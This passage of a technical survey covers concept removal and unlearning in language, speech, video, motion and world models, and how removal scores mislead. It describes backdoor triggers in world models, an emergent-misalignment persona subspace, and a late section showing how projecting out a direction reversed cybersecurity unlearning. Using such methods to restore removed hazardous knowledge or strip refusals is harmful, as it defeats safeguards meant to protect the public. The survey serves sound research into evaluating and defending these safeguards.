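|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 7.71 |
| Last layer, every token | 31.4% | 9.19 |
| Layers 15 to 31, weaker | 32.7% | 8.49 |
| Last layer, gated | 28.6% | 8.58 |

The gate is a small classifier that predicts whether the next token will be toxic. Because the gate makes the edit run less often, the edit can be stronger, and here it removed more toxicity and harmed ordinary text less. Spreading a weaker edit over many layers protected fluency about as well without a classifier. The last-layer edit slows generation by about 3%.

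Toxicity is a general manner of speaking, and neither study tried to remove particular facts. To remove facts, Gated Activation Redirection and Temper-Then-Tilt use a gate or a classifier instead of a fixed projection.

### Stopping a speech model from imitating a person

TruS is the clearest case of removing a function, because the model should keep reading aloud and keep imitating everyone else. Lee and colleagues built it for F5-TTS, a transformer that turns noise into speech over a series of steps. The procedure is:

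1. Run the model on one recording from each of 30 other speakers. Average the feed-forward outputs at every layer and step to get a prototype $P$.
2. Run it on the protected speaker's recording to get the activation $X$ at the same places, and compute the direction $S = (X - P)/\lVert X - P \rVert$.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between $X$ and $P$. Choose the layers where it is lowest on average, using a threshold one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. Within each chosen layer, edit only the steps whose similarity is below that layer's average.
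4. At those places, apply

$$X' = X - \alpha\,(X \cdot S)\,S, \qquad \alpha = 1.2.$$

This is a projection along one direction with a strength above 1, so it removes the whole component and adds a fifth of it back with the opposite sign. It also overshoots the average voice. If the activation is $X = (3, 1)$ and the prototype is $P = (2, 1)$, then $S = (1, 0)$ and the edited activation is $(-0.6, 1)$, which is farther from the prototype than the original was. Subtracting only $S$ would give $(2, 1)$, the prototype itself. Lee and colleagues did not test this version, which might suppress the voice less but also disturb the speech less.

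The first two tests each used ten protected speakers. Word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser transcribes differently from the text.

| Speakers | Similarity, before | Similarity, after | Word error rate, before | Word error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| New to the model | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

TruS suppresses new voices about as well as familiar ones, which retraining cannot do. For new speakers, it adds roughly one error in every 80 words. But the output remains very similar to the suppressed voice. In earlier work by Kim and colleagues, recordings of two different people had a similarity score of about 0.17. If the scales are comparable, TruS moves the voice only a little over a third of the way to a stranger's.

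Lee and colleagues used recordings of actors to test whether TruS preserves emotion. Emotion similarity to the recordings fell only from 0.732 to 0.723, while speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131. However, the unedited model already imitated these actors poorly, so the test does not show how well TruS preserves emotion when it has a strong imitation to suppress.

Of the fine-tuning baselines, SGU reduced similarity to 0.106 for protected speakers, but it also reduced it from 0.678 to 0.290 for everyone else, so the model had largely stopped imitating anyone. TGU kept similarity higher for the other speakers, at 0.549, but left protected speakers at 0.510.

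With TruS, other speakers score exactly 0.678, the same as with the unedited model, because the operator applies it only to people on an opt-out list. This result assumes that the system always recognizes correctly who is on the list. In a real service, a false match would change the voice of someone who never opted out, and a missed match would allow the imitation. A user might cause a miss by altering the recording, which the experiments don't test.

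Editing every layer reduced similarity slightly more for speakers in the training data, to 0.462, but raised their word error rate to 3.71%. For new speakers, using 50 other speakers in the prototype looks better than the recommended 30, with a similarity of 0.484 and a word error rate of 2.35%. The larger pool worked less well for speakers in the training data, whose similarity was 0.525. Some of this variation may be chance, since each test used ten speakers. New speakers are more likely to ask to opt out, so an operator should probably start with the larger pool.

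### Video from five pairs of examples

Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, remove concepts from Open-Sora 2.0, a video generator that accepts both text and an image. They write five pairs of inputs, each with one unsafe and one safe input, and average the differences in activation within the pairs to get a "refusal vector" $r$ for each edited layer.

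To separate the concept from everything else, they use contrastive PCA, which subtracts the variation among neutral prompts before it looks for the main directions:

$$C = C_{\text{pairs}} - a\,C_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Here each $C$ is a covariance matrix and $a$ sets the weight of the neutral prompts. The method keeps the top 100 directions of $C$ as the columns of $U_k$, projects the refusal vector into their span, $r^* = U_kU_k^{\top}r$, and edits the weights:

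$$W' = W\left(I - \lambda\,\frac{r^*r^{*\top}}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}\right).$$

This removes a single direction from each edited matrix, even though the rank is 100. The other dimensions only help clean up that direction. Facchiano and colleagues found that a rank of 100 suppressed the concept better than higher or lower ranks.

It is unclear why so many dimensions help. Five difference vectors span at most four dimensions after centring. By the published formulas, most of the 100 directions must therefore reflect the neutral prompts or be arbitrary, unless the program takes several vectors from each pair. Centring also removes the average difference, which is the refusal vector. The method may work mainly because the plain average of five carefully chosen pairs is a good direction.

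At $\lambda = 1$, GPT-4 judged the following shares of videos to contain the unwanted content:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 74.9% | 5.3% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 73.0% | 33.0% |
| Pornography | 44.7% | 13.4% |
| Dangerous actions | 41.8% | 9.1% |
| Public figures | 10.0% | 2.0% |

One direction can plausibly capture gore because gory scenes share elements such as blood. Trademarks have much less in common with one another, which may explain why a third of those videos still contained one.

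The edit applies to the feed-forward weights in blocks 17 to 19, the last three that handle text and image inputs separately. Extending it back to block 14 still suppressed the concept but caused flicker and drifting colours, and editing earlier blocks made the video steadily worse. A small colour error that may go unnoticed in an image becomes visible in a video once it varies from frame to frame.

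There is little evidence about the effect on unrelated videos. The main quality measure compares unsafe videos with their edited versions, which are supposed to differ, and there is no comparison with another unlearning method. ICE has better evidence about unrelated content because its video tests included unrelated objects.

### Two edits without a projection

Some motion generators do not represent movement as points in a continuous space. They build each animation from a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that each stand for a short piece of movement. De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025), in *Human Motion Unlearning*, use this to remove violent actions such as punching and kicking. Their method, latent code replacement, counts how often each code $k$ occurs in violent and in safe motions:

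$$s_k = \frac{N_k(\text{forget})}{N_k(\text{retain})}.$$

It then overwrites the highest-scoring codes with randomly chosen safe ones. The engineer doesn't have to estimate a direction or set a strength, but does need a large set of labelled motions to count the codes.

The table gives results for the model MoMask. FID measures the distance between generated and real motions, so on violent prompts a higher score means the output looks less like real violence. The target is the score of a model retrained without violent motions.

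| Model | FID, violent prompts | FID, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.064 |
| Retrained on safe motions | 13.64 | 0.093 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.59 | 0.088 |
| UCE | 25.04 | 0.395 |
| RECE | 58.49 | 12.557 |
| Latent code replacement | 12.43 | 0.077 |

On violent prompts, code replacement gives the results closest to retraining, and it does little harm to results on safe prompts. De Matteis and colleagues had to adapt UCE and RECE from image models, and RECE badly damaged safe motions.

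Replacing codes in a codebook has limited side effects, because a motion that uses none of the replaced codes decodes exactly as before. But this method can miss violence that arises from the order of harmless movements. A punch, for example, consists of pulling the arm back and swinging it forward, and each half may be common in safe motions.

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) changes individual units instead of directions, and so far its evidence comes only from image classifiers. The method runs the classifier on images of the class to forget and finds the late-layer units that respond most. It weakens the weights into and out of those units, then repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. It needs no gradients or retained images.

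On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, UnAct reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.3% to 0% and kept accuracy on the other classes at 95.6%. It worked almost as well with five images of the forgotten class as with all of them. With so few images, two competing gradient-based methods ruined the classifier. On a vision transformer, UnAct left 5% accuracy on the forgotten class, and accuracy on the other classes was 6.5 points lower than after retraining.

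These results are less impressive than they look because, as Muizz and colleagues point out, deleting the class's output score does about as well on ResNet-18. A simple classifier trained on the edited network's features could also still identify the forgotten class almost perfectly. UnAct suggests that a handful of examples can be enough to locate a feature, but nobody has shown that this version works for a generator.

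### World models and stored statistics

A world model learns from recorded experience how actions change a robot and its surroundings. A planner can use the model to test actions before the robot moves. Faults in the recordings lead to faulty plans. For example, an attacker may have planted a trigger that reverses the predicted velocity, or the floor may have had different friction when the recordings were made.

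ADE (He and Zhang, 2026) reverses the usual procedure by estimating the subspace of what should stay, and its projection step edits only outside that subspace. It does not need the retained recordings if the developer saved certain totals during training. For each editable layer, these are the number of inputs $n$, their sum $\sum u$ and the sum of their outer products $\sum uu^{\top}$. The layers that predict rewards and the next state also need $\sum y$ and $\sum yu^{\top}$, where $y$ is the target output. Subtracting the same totals for the corrupted segments gives exact totals for everything else.

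Suppose a layer received the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 10, and 10 was corrupt. The stored count, sum and sum of squares are 4, 16 and 114. Subtracting the corrupt input's contributions of 1, 10 and 100 leaves 3, 6 and 14, so the clean inputs have a mean of 2 and a sum of squared deviations of $14 - 3 \cdot 2^2 = 2$.

With vectors, the squared deviations form a scatter matrix $S_r$ for the retained data. ADE applies an SVD to it and sets the number of directions with the usual energy threshold. If $U_r$ holds these directions, $\Pi = I - U_rU_r^{\top}$ projects onto everything outside them. With $S_a$ as the scatter of the corrupted data around the retained mean $\bar u_r$, the edit is

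$$\Delta W = W\,\Pi S_a \Pi\,\left(\Pi(S_r + S_a)\Pi + \lambda \bar s I\right)^{-1}\Pi,$$

$$W' = W - \Delta W, \qquad b' = b + \Delta W\,\bar u_r.$$

Here $b$ is the layer's bias, $\bar s$ is the average retained scatter per dimension, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Along a single outside direction, the formula removes a share

$$\frac{s_a}{s_r + s_a + \lambda \bar s}$$

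of the layer's response. If $s_a = 9$, $s_r = 0.5$ and $\lambda \bar s = 0.5$, it removes 90%. If the retained data also vary by 9 there, it removes only 49%. This is graded removal, with the grade set by how much the retained data use each direction.

The bias change keeps the output for an average retained input exactly the same and moves a trigger's response toward normal motion. Without this change, the response would shrink toward zero, and in a world model zero can mean that the robot stops moving.

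Because $\Delta W U_r = 0$, this edit cannot affect inputs inside the retained subspace. This protects good predictions but also prevents projection from correcting outdated physics. A robot passes through similar positions and speeds on slippery and rough floors, so the corrupted data lie in the same directions as the retained data. ADE therefore needs two more closed-form steps. One weakens directions in which the corrupted data vary unusually strongly compared with the retained data. The other fits the layers that predict rewards and the next state to the retained statistics.

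Editing order matters more than in an image model. A corrupted input changes the hidden state, which affects every later prediction in the same run. ADE therefore treats everything after the corruption as affected, up to the next reset. It edits the input layer first and reruns the affected segments. It then does the same for the layers that read observations and for the hidden state, and edits the decoder and prediction layers last.

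With one fixed configuration, ADE outperformed seven tuned baselines on DreamerV1, a widely used world model, across three simulated robots. On two of the robots, it removed the velocity-reversing trigger 4.4 times faster than fine-tuning. The same settings also worked on DreamerV3. However, only the projection step protects retained behaviour exactly. For the damping step, He and Zhang prove only a limit on how much it can disturb that behaviour.

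### How the cases compare

| Feature | Examples needed | Directions removed | Where | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic words, GLOSS | 500 sentence pairs | 5 to 14, shared by all edited layers | Many feed-forward layers | Perplexity up 5% to 18% |
| Toxic words, gradients | 2,000 prompts | 1,024 | Last layer | Perplexity up 15% to 36%, except on GPT-2 Medium |
| A speaker's voice | 1 recording and 30 other speakers | 1 per layer and step | Selected feed-forward layers and steps | More misread words for new speakers |
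| Video concepts | 5 pairs | 1 per edited matrix | Three late blocks | Flicker if more blocks are edited |
| Triggers in a world model | Stored totals and the corrupted segments | Graded; only the projection step stays outside the retained subspace | Input, hidden-state and output layers | Some change to retained behaviour |

The evidence that a feature is low-dimensional is strongest for explicit vocabulary. Removing a few directions had a large effect on six language models, while removing random directions did not. The number of directions still depends on a chosen threshold, and removing larger subspaces reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity. For voices and trademarks, removing a single direction left much of the feature in place. These features may need more directions, or the single direction may have been poorly estimated. The results can't distinguish between these explanations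 because neither study removed two or more directions from the same place.

Results on which layers to edit agree better across systems. Editing early layers badly damaged Mistral 7B and gradually degraded Open-Sora, probably because every later layer processes the altered vectors. Editing only the last layer avoids this but requires one large correction. Modest edits to several middle or late layers seem the best starting point for a language or video model. World models are an exception, because a trigger that gets past the input layer stays in the hidden state for the rest of the run.

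## Measuring removal and side effects

Researchers have tested the edits described so far with different prompts, detectors and settings, so few of their scores are directly comparable. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular edit works has to test it, preferably in this order:

1. Fix the pass criteria, prompts, random seeds and statistics before generating any outputs.
2. Test direct prompts that name the target.
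3. Test paraphrases, including descriptions that avoid the name and more specific versions of the target.
4. Test related concepts that the model should keep.
5. Test unrelated concepts.
6. Measure general quality on ordinary prompts.

The engineer should also run every test on the unedited model with the same seeds, to distinguish damage from weaknesses the model already had.

### Fixing the criteria first

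Someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that the edit passes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns about this form of selection bias. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a strict remedy, in which the researchers archive the thresholds, the seeds and the wording of every possible claim before they measure anything, and never lower a threshold afterwards.

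For example, *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) required an edited language model to answer at most 15% of questions about the forgotten facts, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on other facts, and have a perplexity at most 1.2 times the original. On one model, the fine-tuning method NPO could not meet these limits in the first run. Kaleem then reran it with a perplexity limit of 1.35 and reported those results separately.

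Criteria fixed in advance can also reveal side effects that the main result does not show. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projected a small subspace out of a language model's activations while fine-tuning it to give reckless financial advice. The share of harmful answers on other topics fell from 27.7% to 0%. The paper had also required the fine-tuned behaviour to change by no more than 5 points, but it fell from 90.2% to 0%. This requirement may have been impossible to meet, since reckless advice is itself harmful, but the failure shows that the edit was not selective.

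### Prompts beyond the target's name

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a test built from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Its 5,056 prompts combine each object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". The paper tests six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion.

Erasing "bird" stopped the model from drawing birds when the prompt asked for a bird, but not when it asked for a red bird. Across all the variants, CLIP still detected the target in 23% to 34% of images, compared with 93% before the edits. Erasing a whole category worked much worse. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 92% to 95% of the time, almost the same as before. Engineers who want to remove a category should therefore include its members in the forget set.

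The edits also damaged other objects, especially similar ones. Erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Sometimes an attribute of the erased object moved to something else. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. This leakage rose from 35% of images to between 52% and 61%, so some test prompts should mention the target together with an object to keep.

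*EMMA* (2025) reports that erasure methods also have trouble blocking a concept when the prompt describes it indirectly, and preserving other concepts that look similar. It also reports that some methods increase gender and ethnic bias, so a quality test for an image model should check the gender and ethnicity of the people in its images.

Related and unrelated concepts need separate scores because an average over both can hide damage to the related ones. Cywiński and Deja measure accuracy both within the target's domain and outside it. After erasing a style, for example, they check other styles and objects. To test unrelated concepts, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) erases 13 concepts and uses the other 12 as controls for each, with 10 images per control. This test is easy to run, but it reveals little about closely related concepts unless the list happens to include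 some.

### How the common scores mislead

A detector rate is the share of outputs in which a program finds the target, so its reliability depends on the program's accuracy. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked several common detectors on generated images with and without the target. The table includes CLIP accuracy, which *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) defines with two captions, one for the target and one for something else. An image counts as containing the target if it matches the target's caption better. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

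| Detector | Target | Target images found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 0% |
| CLIP accuracy | Nudity | 99.4% | 43.6% |
| CLIP accuracy | Van Gogh's style | 78.8% | 4.7% |
| CLIP accuracy | Church | 99.1% | 0.2% |

NudeNet, which was used for many of the nudity results in earlier sections, misses more than four in ten nude images. If it flags 10% of an edited model's images, probably about 17% contain nudity. A comparison between two models may still be fair if NudeNet misses the same share for both, but an edit could make the remaining nudity harder to detect.

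Liu and colleagues trained a new detector that found 99% of the generated nude images. The detector covers only four targets. Its test images came from the same sources as its training images, so it may do worse on images from an edited model.

CLIP scores, which use the cosine similarity between image and caption embeddings, are even less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that scores overlapped substantially between images with and without nudity, and between images with and without Van Gogh's style. A lower average score can show that an edit had some effect, but a single image's score does not reliably show whether the target is present.

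FID compares two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the edit. Moving it by 5 in 2% of the images gives an FID of about 0.06, and so does moving it by 0.25 in every image, even though the first edit may have ruined one concept completely and the second may be invisible.

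Perplexity has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)\right).$$

If an edit lowers the probability of one token in every thousand from 0.9 to 0.001, perplexity rises by only 0.7%, even though that token may be the name or date that matters in the sentence.

Task accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, depends on how the program picks tokens. Most tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but chatbots often sample. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) examined a language model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the expected leakage was above 10%, though the actual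 leakage may have been smaller.

*Leak@k* (2025) adds that averaging over samples hides the effect of repeated attempts. A fact that appears in 5% of answers has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20.

### Why a broken model can pass

An image model that produces only noise would do very well on most tests of forgetting. A detector would not find the target in its images, and the CLIP score for the target would be low. FID would be high, which *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) treats as a sign of better unlearning.

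A model can give fewer harmful answers because it has become incoherent, not because it has become safer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* added a harmful direction to a language model's activations in increasing doses. At a dose of 0.3, 45.4% of answers were harmful. At 0.5, the figure fell to 5.4%, but only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, and most of those were harmful.

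Removal and quality therefore belong in the same report. For the target prompts, the clearest way to report both is to count the outputs that show the target, those that show an acceptable alternative, and those that are unusable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly gives failure rates with and without gibberish. One of its models produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and another almost never did, so counting gibberish as failure changes how the two compare.

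### FADE

The scores above look for particular answers or visual features. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, instead compare the full range of outputs from two models. Their measure, FADE, needs a reference model trained without the unwanted material. If $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the reference and edited models give to an output $x$ for the prompt $c$, then

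$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right].$$

The first term is large if the edited model rarely produces what the reference model produces, and the second is large if the reference model rarely produces what the edited model produces. The score is zero if the two models are identical.

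FADE can penalise a refusal as heavily as a leak. Suppose someone asks about a forgotten author's job. The reference model guesses 98% of the time and declines to answer 2% of the time, while the edited model guesses 2% of the time and declines 98% of the time. If their guesses are otherwise alike, FADE is about 7.5. It would also be about 7.5 for an unedited model that gives the true answer 98% of the time when the reference model gives it 2% of the time.

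For language models, Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question and calculate how likely each model is to produce the other's answers. Exact probabilities take too much computation for images, so they estimate the difference from how well each model predicts the noise in an image. They also compare reference models trained from different random seeds with one another, which gives the lowest score an edit could realistically reach.

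The table shows their results for erasing Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. All four methods work by fine-tuning.

| Model | Not classified as Van Gogh | Other styles recognised | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Trained without the style | 99% | 93% | 1.9 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

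EDiff and ESD pass the standard classifier test almost perfectly, but they leave the model further from the reference model than it was before editing. The other two methods also increase the distance, and the same happened with Monet and Picasso. When someone asks for a Van Gogh, the reference model produces images in a consistent but wrong style, whereas models edited with EDiff or ESD produce images with hardly any style. This difference could also reveal that someone had edited the model.

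FADE does not replace a quality test, because SHS has the best FADE of the four methods here but does the most damage to other styles. The reference model may also be imperfect. If it started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the edited models did, its earlier training probably included Van Gogh's paintings, which may partly explain its wavy pictures in blue and brown.

The results for language models don't have this problem, because the authors in the TOFU benchmark are invented. Cho and colleagues tested five fine-tuning methods, and none came close to the reference models' baseline. Two of the methods moved further from the reference as training continued. A method called IHL scored almost perfectly on TOFU's own test after forgetting 10% of the authors, but the resulting model answered a question about an author's father by repeating the word "the".

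TOFU's forget quality score also depends heavily on whether the tester uses paraphrased or original answers. With paraphrases, the logarithm of the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, although the model still gave some answers word for word. With the original answers, the logarithm was −31.05. Even −5.03 indicates a clear difference from the reference model, so a strict reader would not count it as a pass.

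These experiments included no projection methods, so they don't show how an orthogonal projection would score.

### When a reference model is missing or wrong

A reference model is often unavailable because retraining costs too much or the developer lacks the training data. It can also be the wrong standard, as with the retrained speech model that still imitated people whose voices were not in its training data. FADE can also penalise a plain picture or a polite refusal, which a company may prefer.

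When removing a function, an engineer should describe what the model ought to do, as Kim and colleagues did for protected voices. Liu and colleagues give similar guidance for images. A prompt for a naked person on a beach should produce a clothed person on a beach, and a prompt for an apple on a table should produce the table without the apple. If the target fills the whole picture, as an ocean can, a blank image is acceptable.

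Some researchers compare the edited model's image with the one the original model generates when the target is left out of the prompt. For nudity, they also run a person detector to check that the person is still in the image. The comparison is imperfect because the original model sometimes generates the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Sweeping rank and strength

One setting is not enough to judge a method, because rank and strength affect both removal and damage. Trying ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 with strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives 20 edited versions. For each version, the engineer plots how often the target survives against how often the model still draws related concepts correctly. The best settings form the Pareto front, meaning that no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The best of 20 versions may score well partly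 by luck, so the engineer should choose a setting with one set of prompts and report its results on another.

The effect of unlearning can change abruptly with strength. The fine-tuning method in *ForgetMe* (2025) worked only at strengths of 0.9 or more, so a sweep may need smaller steps near the top of the range. Results can also vary widely between targets. For one method in *I-CARE* (2026), they were scattered and only a few were good, so a test on one or two targets could easily mislead.

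To compare two methods fairly, the engineer should look at points where they remove the same amount. Here is an invented example:

| Strength | A: target left | A: related concepts kept | B: target left | B: related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 96% | 22% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 92% | 10% | 89% |
| 1 | 4% | 84% | 6% | 86% |

At full strength, B seems to do less damage than A, but it also removes less of the target. When both leave 10% of the target, A keeps more of the related concepts than B.

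*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) starts from the other side. It mixes each model's old and new weights until the models retain equally much, and then compares removal. For a projection written into the weights, mixing is the same as changing the strength:

$$(1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\,W(I - UU^{\top}) = W(I - \alpha\,UU^{\top}).$$

Some methods never reach the chosen level, and a report should state such failures plainly. In Kaleem's tests, gradient difference, a fine-tuning method, failed to meet the limits on either model. Matching methods also requires running all of them. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* takes its baseline figures from AdaVD's evaluation, so each baseline stays at the setting used there.

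### Separating projection from smoothing

If an edit combines projection with a higher temperature or another kind of smoothing, the engineer needs at least five versions to find out what each part does. The figures here are invented:

| Version | Target still appears |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Projection only | 20% |
| Smoothing only | 70% |
| Both | 12% |
| Random subspace of equal rank, with smoothing | 69% |

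Projecting out a random subspace adds almost nothing to smoothing, so the benefit of projection comes from the estimated directions. Smoothing removes 10 points on its own, which is 12.5% of the original rate, and 8 points after projection, which is 40% of the remaining rate. Its effect after projection is therefore slightly smaller in absolute terms but larger in relative terms. The engineer should decide beforehand which comparison matters, and should also measure quality for all five versions.

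A gate needs a different test because it does nothing without an edit to control. The useful comparisons are with an always-on projection and with a gate that switches on at random for the same share of prompts. The second comparison shows whether any benefit comes from picking the right prompts or only from editing fewer of them.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used random subspaces as a control to check whether removing a property from a language model's activations did more than removing the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested INLP, an older projection method, in three cases. In two of them, random projections affected the main task more than INLP did.

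One random subspace isn't enough, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports large differences between draws. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses 10 random directions for each comparison.

A random-subspace control may be too easy to beat, even with many draws. A random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains on average $k/d$ of a vector's squared length. For 4 of 5,120 dimensions, that is 0.08%, so removing it hardly changes the activation. Directions estimated from real examples usually contain much more. An engineer could add a stricter control by projecting out an unrelated concept that accounts for a similar share of the squared length.

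### How many trials are enough

Suppose an engineer runs 300 independent trials and the target never appears. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$. After about 300 trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about 1%, and a service that makes a million images under the same conditions could produce the target up to about 10,000 times. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

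*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 samples per model typically contain no failures. Finding none puts the rate below about 0.15% but cannot show whether one model fails less often than another. Detecting larger differences also takes more images than many papers use. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 5% requires about 430 independent images from each model.

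Missed detections weaken the result further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for drug research, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If a detector finds only 57% of failures, as NudeNet does with nude images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7% after 300 trials with no detections.

Several images from one prompt are not independent trials either, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by grouping repeated samples. *TILDE* (2026) uses 20 prompts per concept with 8 images each. If all 160 images were independent, seeing no failures would mean a failure rate below 1.9%. If the images from each prompt always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the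 failure rate could be as high as 14%. Using 160 different prompts with one image each would make a stronger test for the same computation.

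## Whether the function is gone or only hidden

A full projection sets a vector's component in the feature subspace to exactly zero, so it is tempting to say that the model has lost the feature. That could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | How to test it | What a projection supports |
|---|---|---|
| The feature no longer appears on ordinary prompts | Count failures on a fixed set of varied prompts | Often a large reduction, sometimes almost to zero |
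| It resists determined prompting | Count failures against people or programs that keep trying | A partial reduction that varies with the attack |
| Nobody can read it from the activations | Train a new classifier on the edited activations | Only that the removed directions are empty where the edit applies |
| Later training does not bring it back | Fine-tune the model and repeat the tests | Nothing by itself |

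Most published scores for projection concern the first claim. The nudity tests in CURE and ICE also give some evidence on the second claim. Attacks in those tests succeeded between 1% and 28% of the time.

### What a projection leaves in the model

Projection does offer one guarantee about reading activations. A linear classifier multiplies the edited activation by a vector of weights $w$, and

$$w^{\top}(I - UU^{\top})h = \left[(I - UU^{\top})w\right]^{\top}h.$$

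The part of the classifier's weights inside the subspace has no effect, whatever the classifier learns. But the feature may also extend along directions that the engineer's examples did not reveal, and a linear classifier can use those.

A nonlinear classifier can detect traces of a feature that linear classifiers miss. Suppose two of the remaining entries are $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ when the feature is present, and $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ when it is absent. Both groups average to zero, so a contrast of averages cannot detect the feature, and no straight line separates the groups. But the product of the two entries separates them perfectly, because it is $1$ when the feature is present and $-1$ when it is absent. *SCOPE*'s deletion criterion considers only linear classifiers, so it would not rule out such a trace. The later layers of a generator are also nonlinear, so they could use it.

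The feature can also remain elsewhere in the network. Layers before the edit still compute it, and any connection that bypasses the edited layer still carries it. In Stable Diffusion, editing cross-attention stops the prompt from triggering a concept, but it doesn't change the layers that turn a rough shape into a face or a body. The model may still be able to draw the concept, even if it is hard to produce with any prompt.

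Facts in language models seem especially hard to remove with one edit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An edit that blocks one path may therefore leave the fact recoverable through the others.

Studies of fine-tuning methods show that models often retain information even when they score well on unlearning tests. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, report that many methods succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer align with the classifier, while the hidden features still distinguish the forgotten material well. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four methods for making code-writing models forget outdated library features, and found that linear classifiers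 could still tell the outdated features from the current ones in the models' activations. Goel (2026) links such leftover information to actual risk, finding that the information a model shares with its unedited version correlated with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the forgotten content.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a second study by the same two researchers, examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test, about the score expected from guessing. When the researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of 23 models still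 ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

For two of the methods, training had shifted the model's activations in the same direction whenever a question concerned cybersecurity. Projecting out that direction reversed the unlearning: the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. A projection used for unlearning would be harder to reverse at the same place, because it discards the component instead of adding a shift, but the earlier layers would still compute that component.

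The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a test of whether models had kept their biology knowledge and only learned to refuse. In the only model where the experiment worked properly, removing the refusal direction did not restore the knowledge, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. The knowledge was therefore not hidden behind simple refusal in that model, though it might survive in another form.

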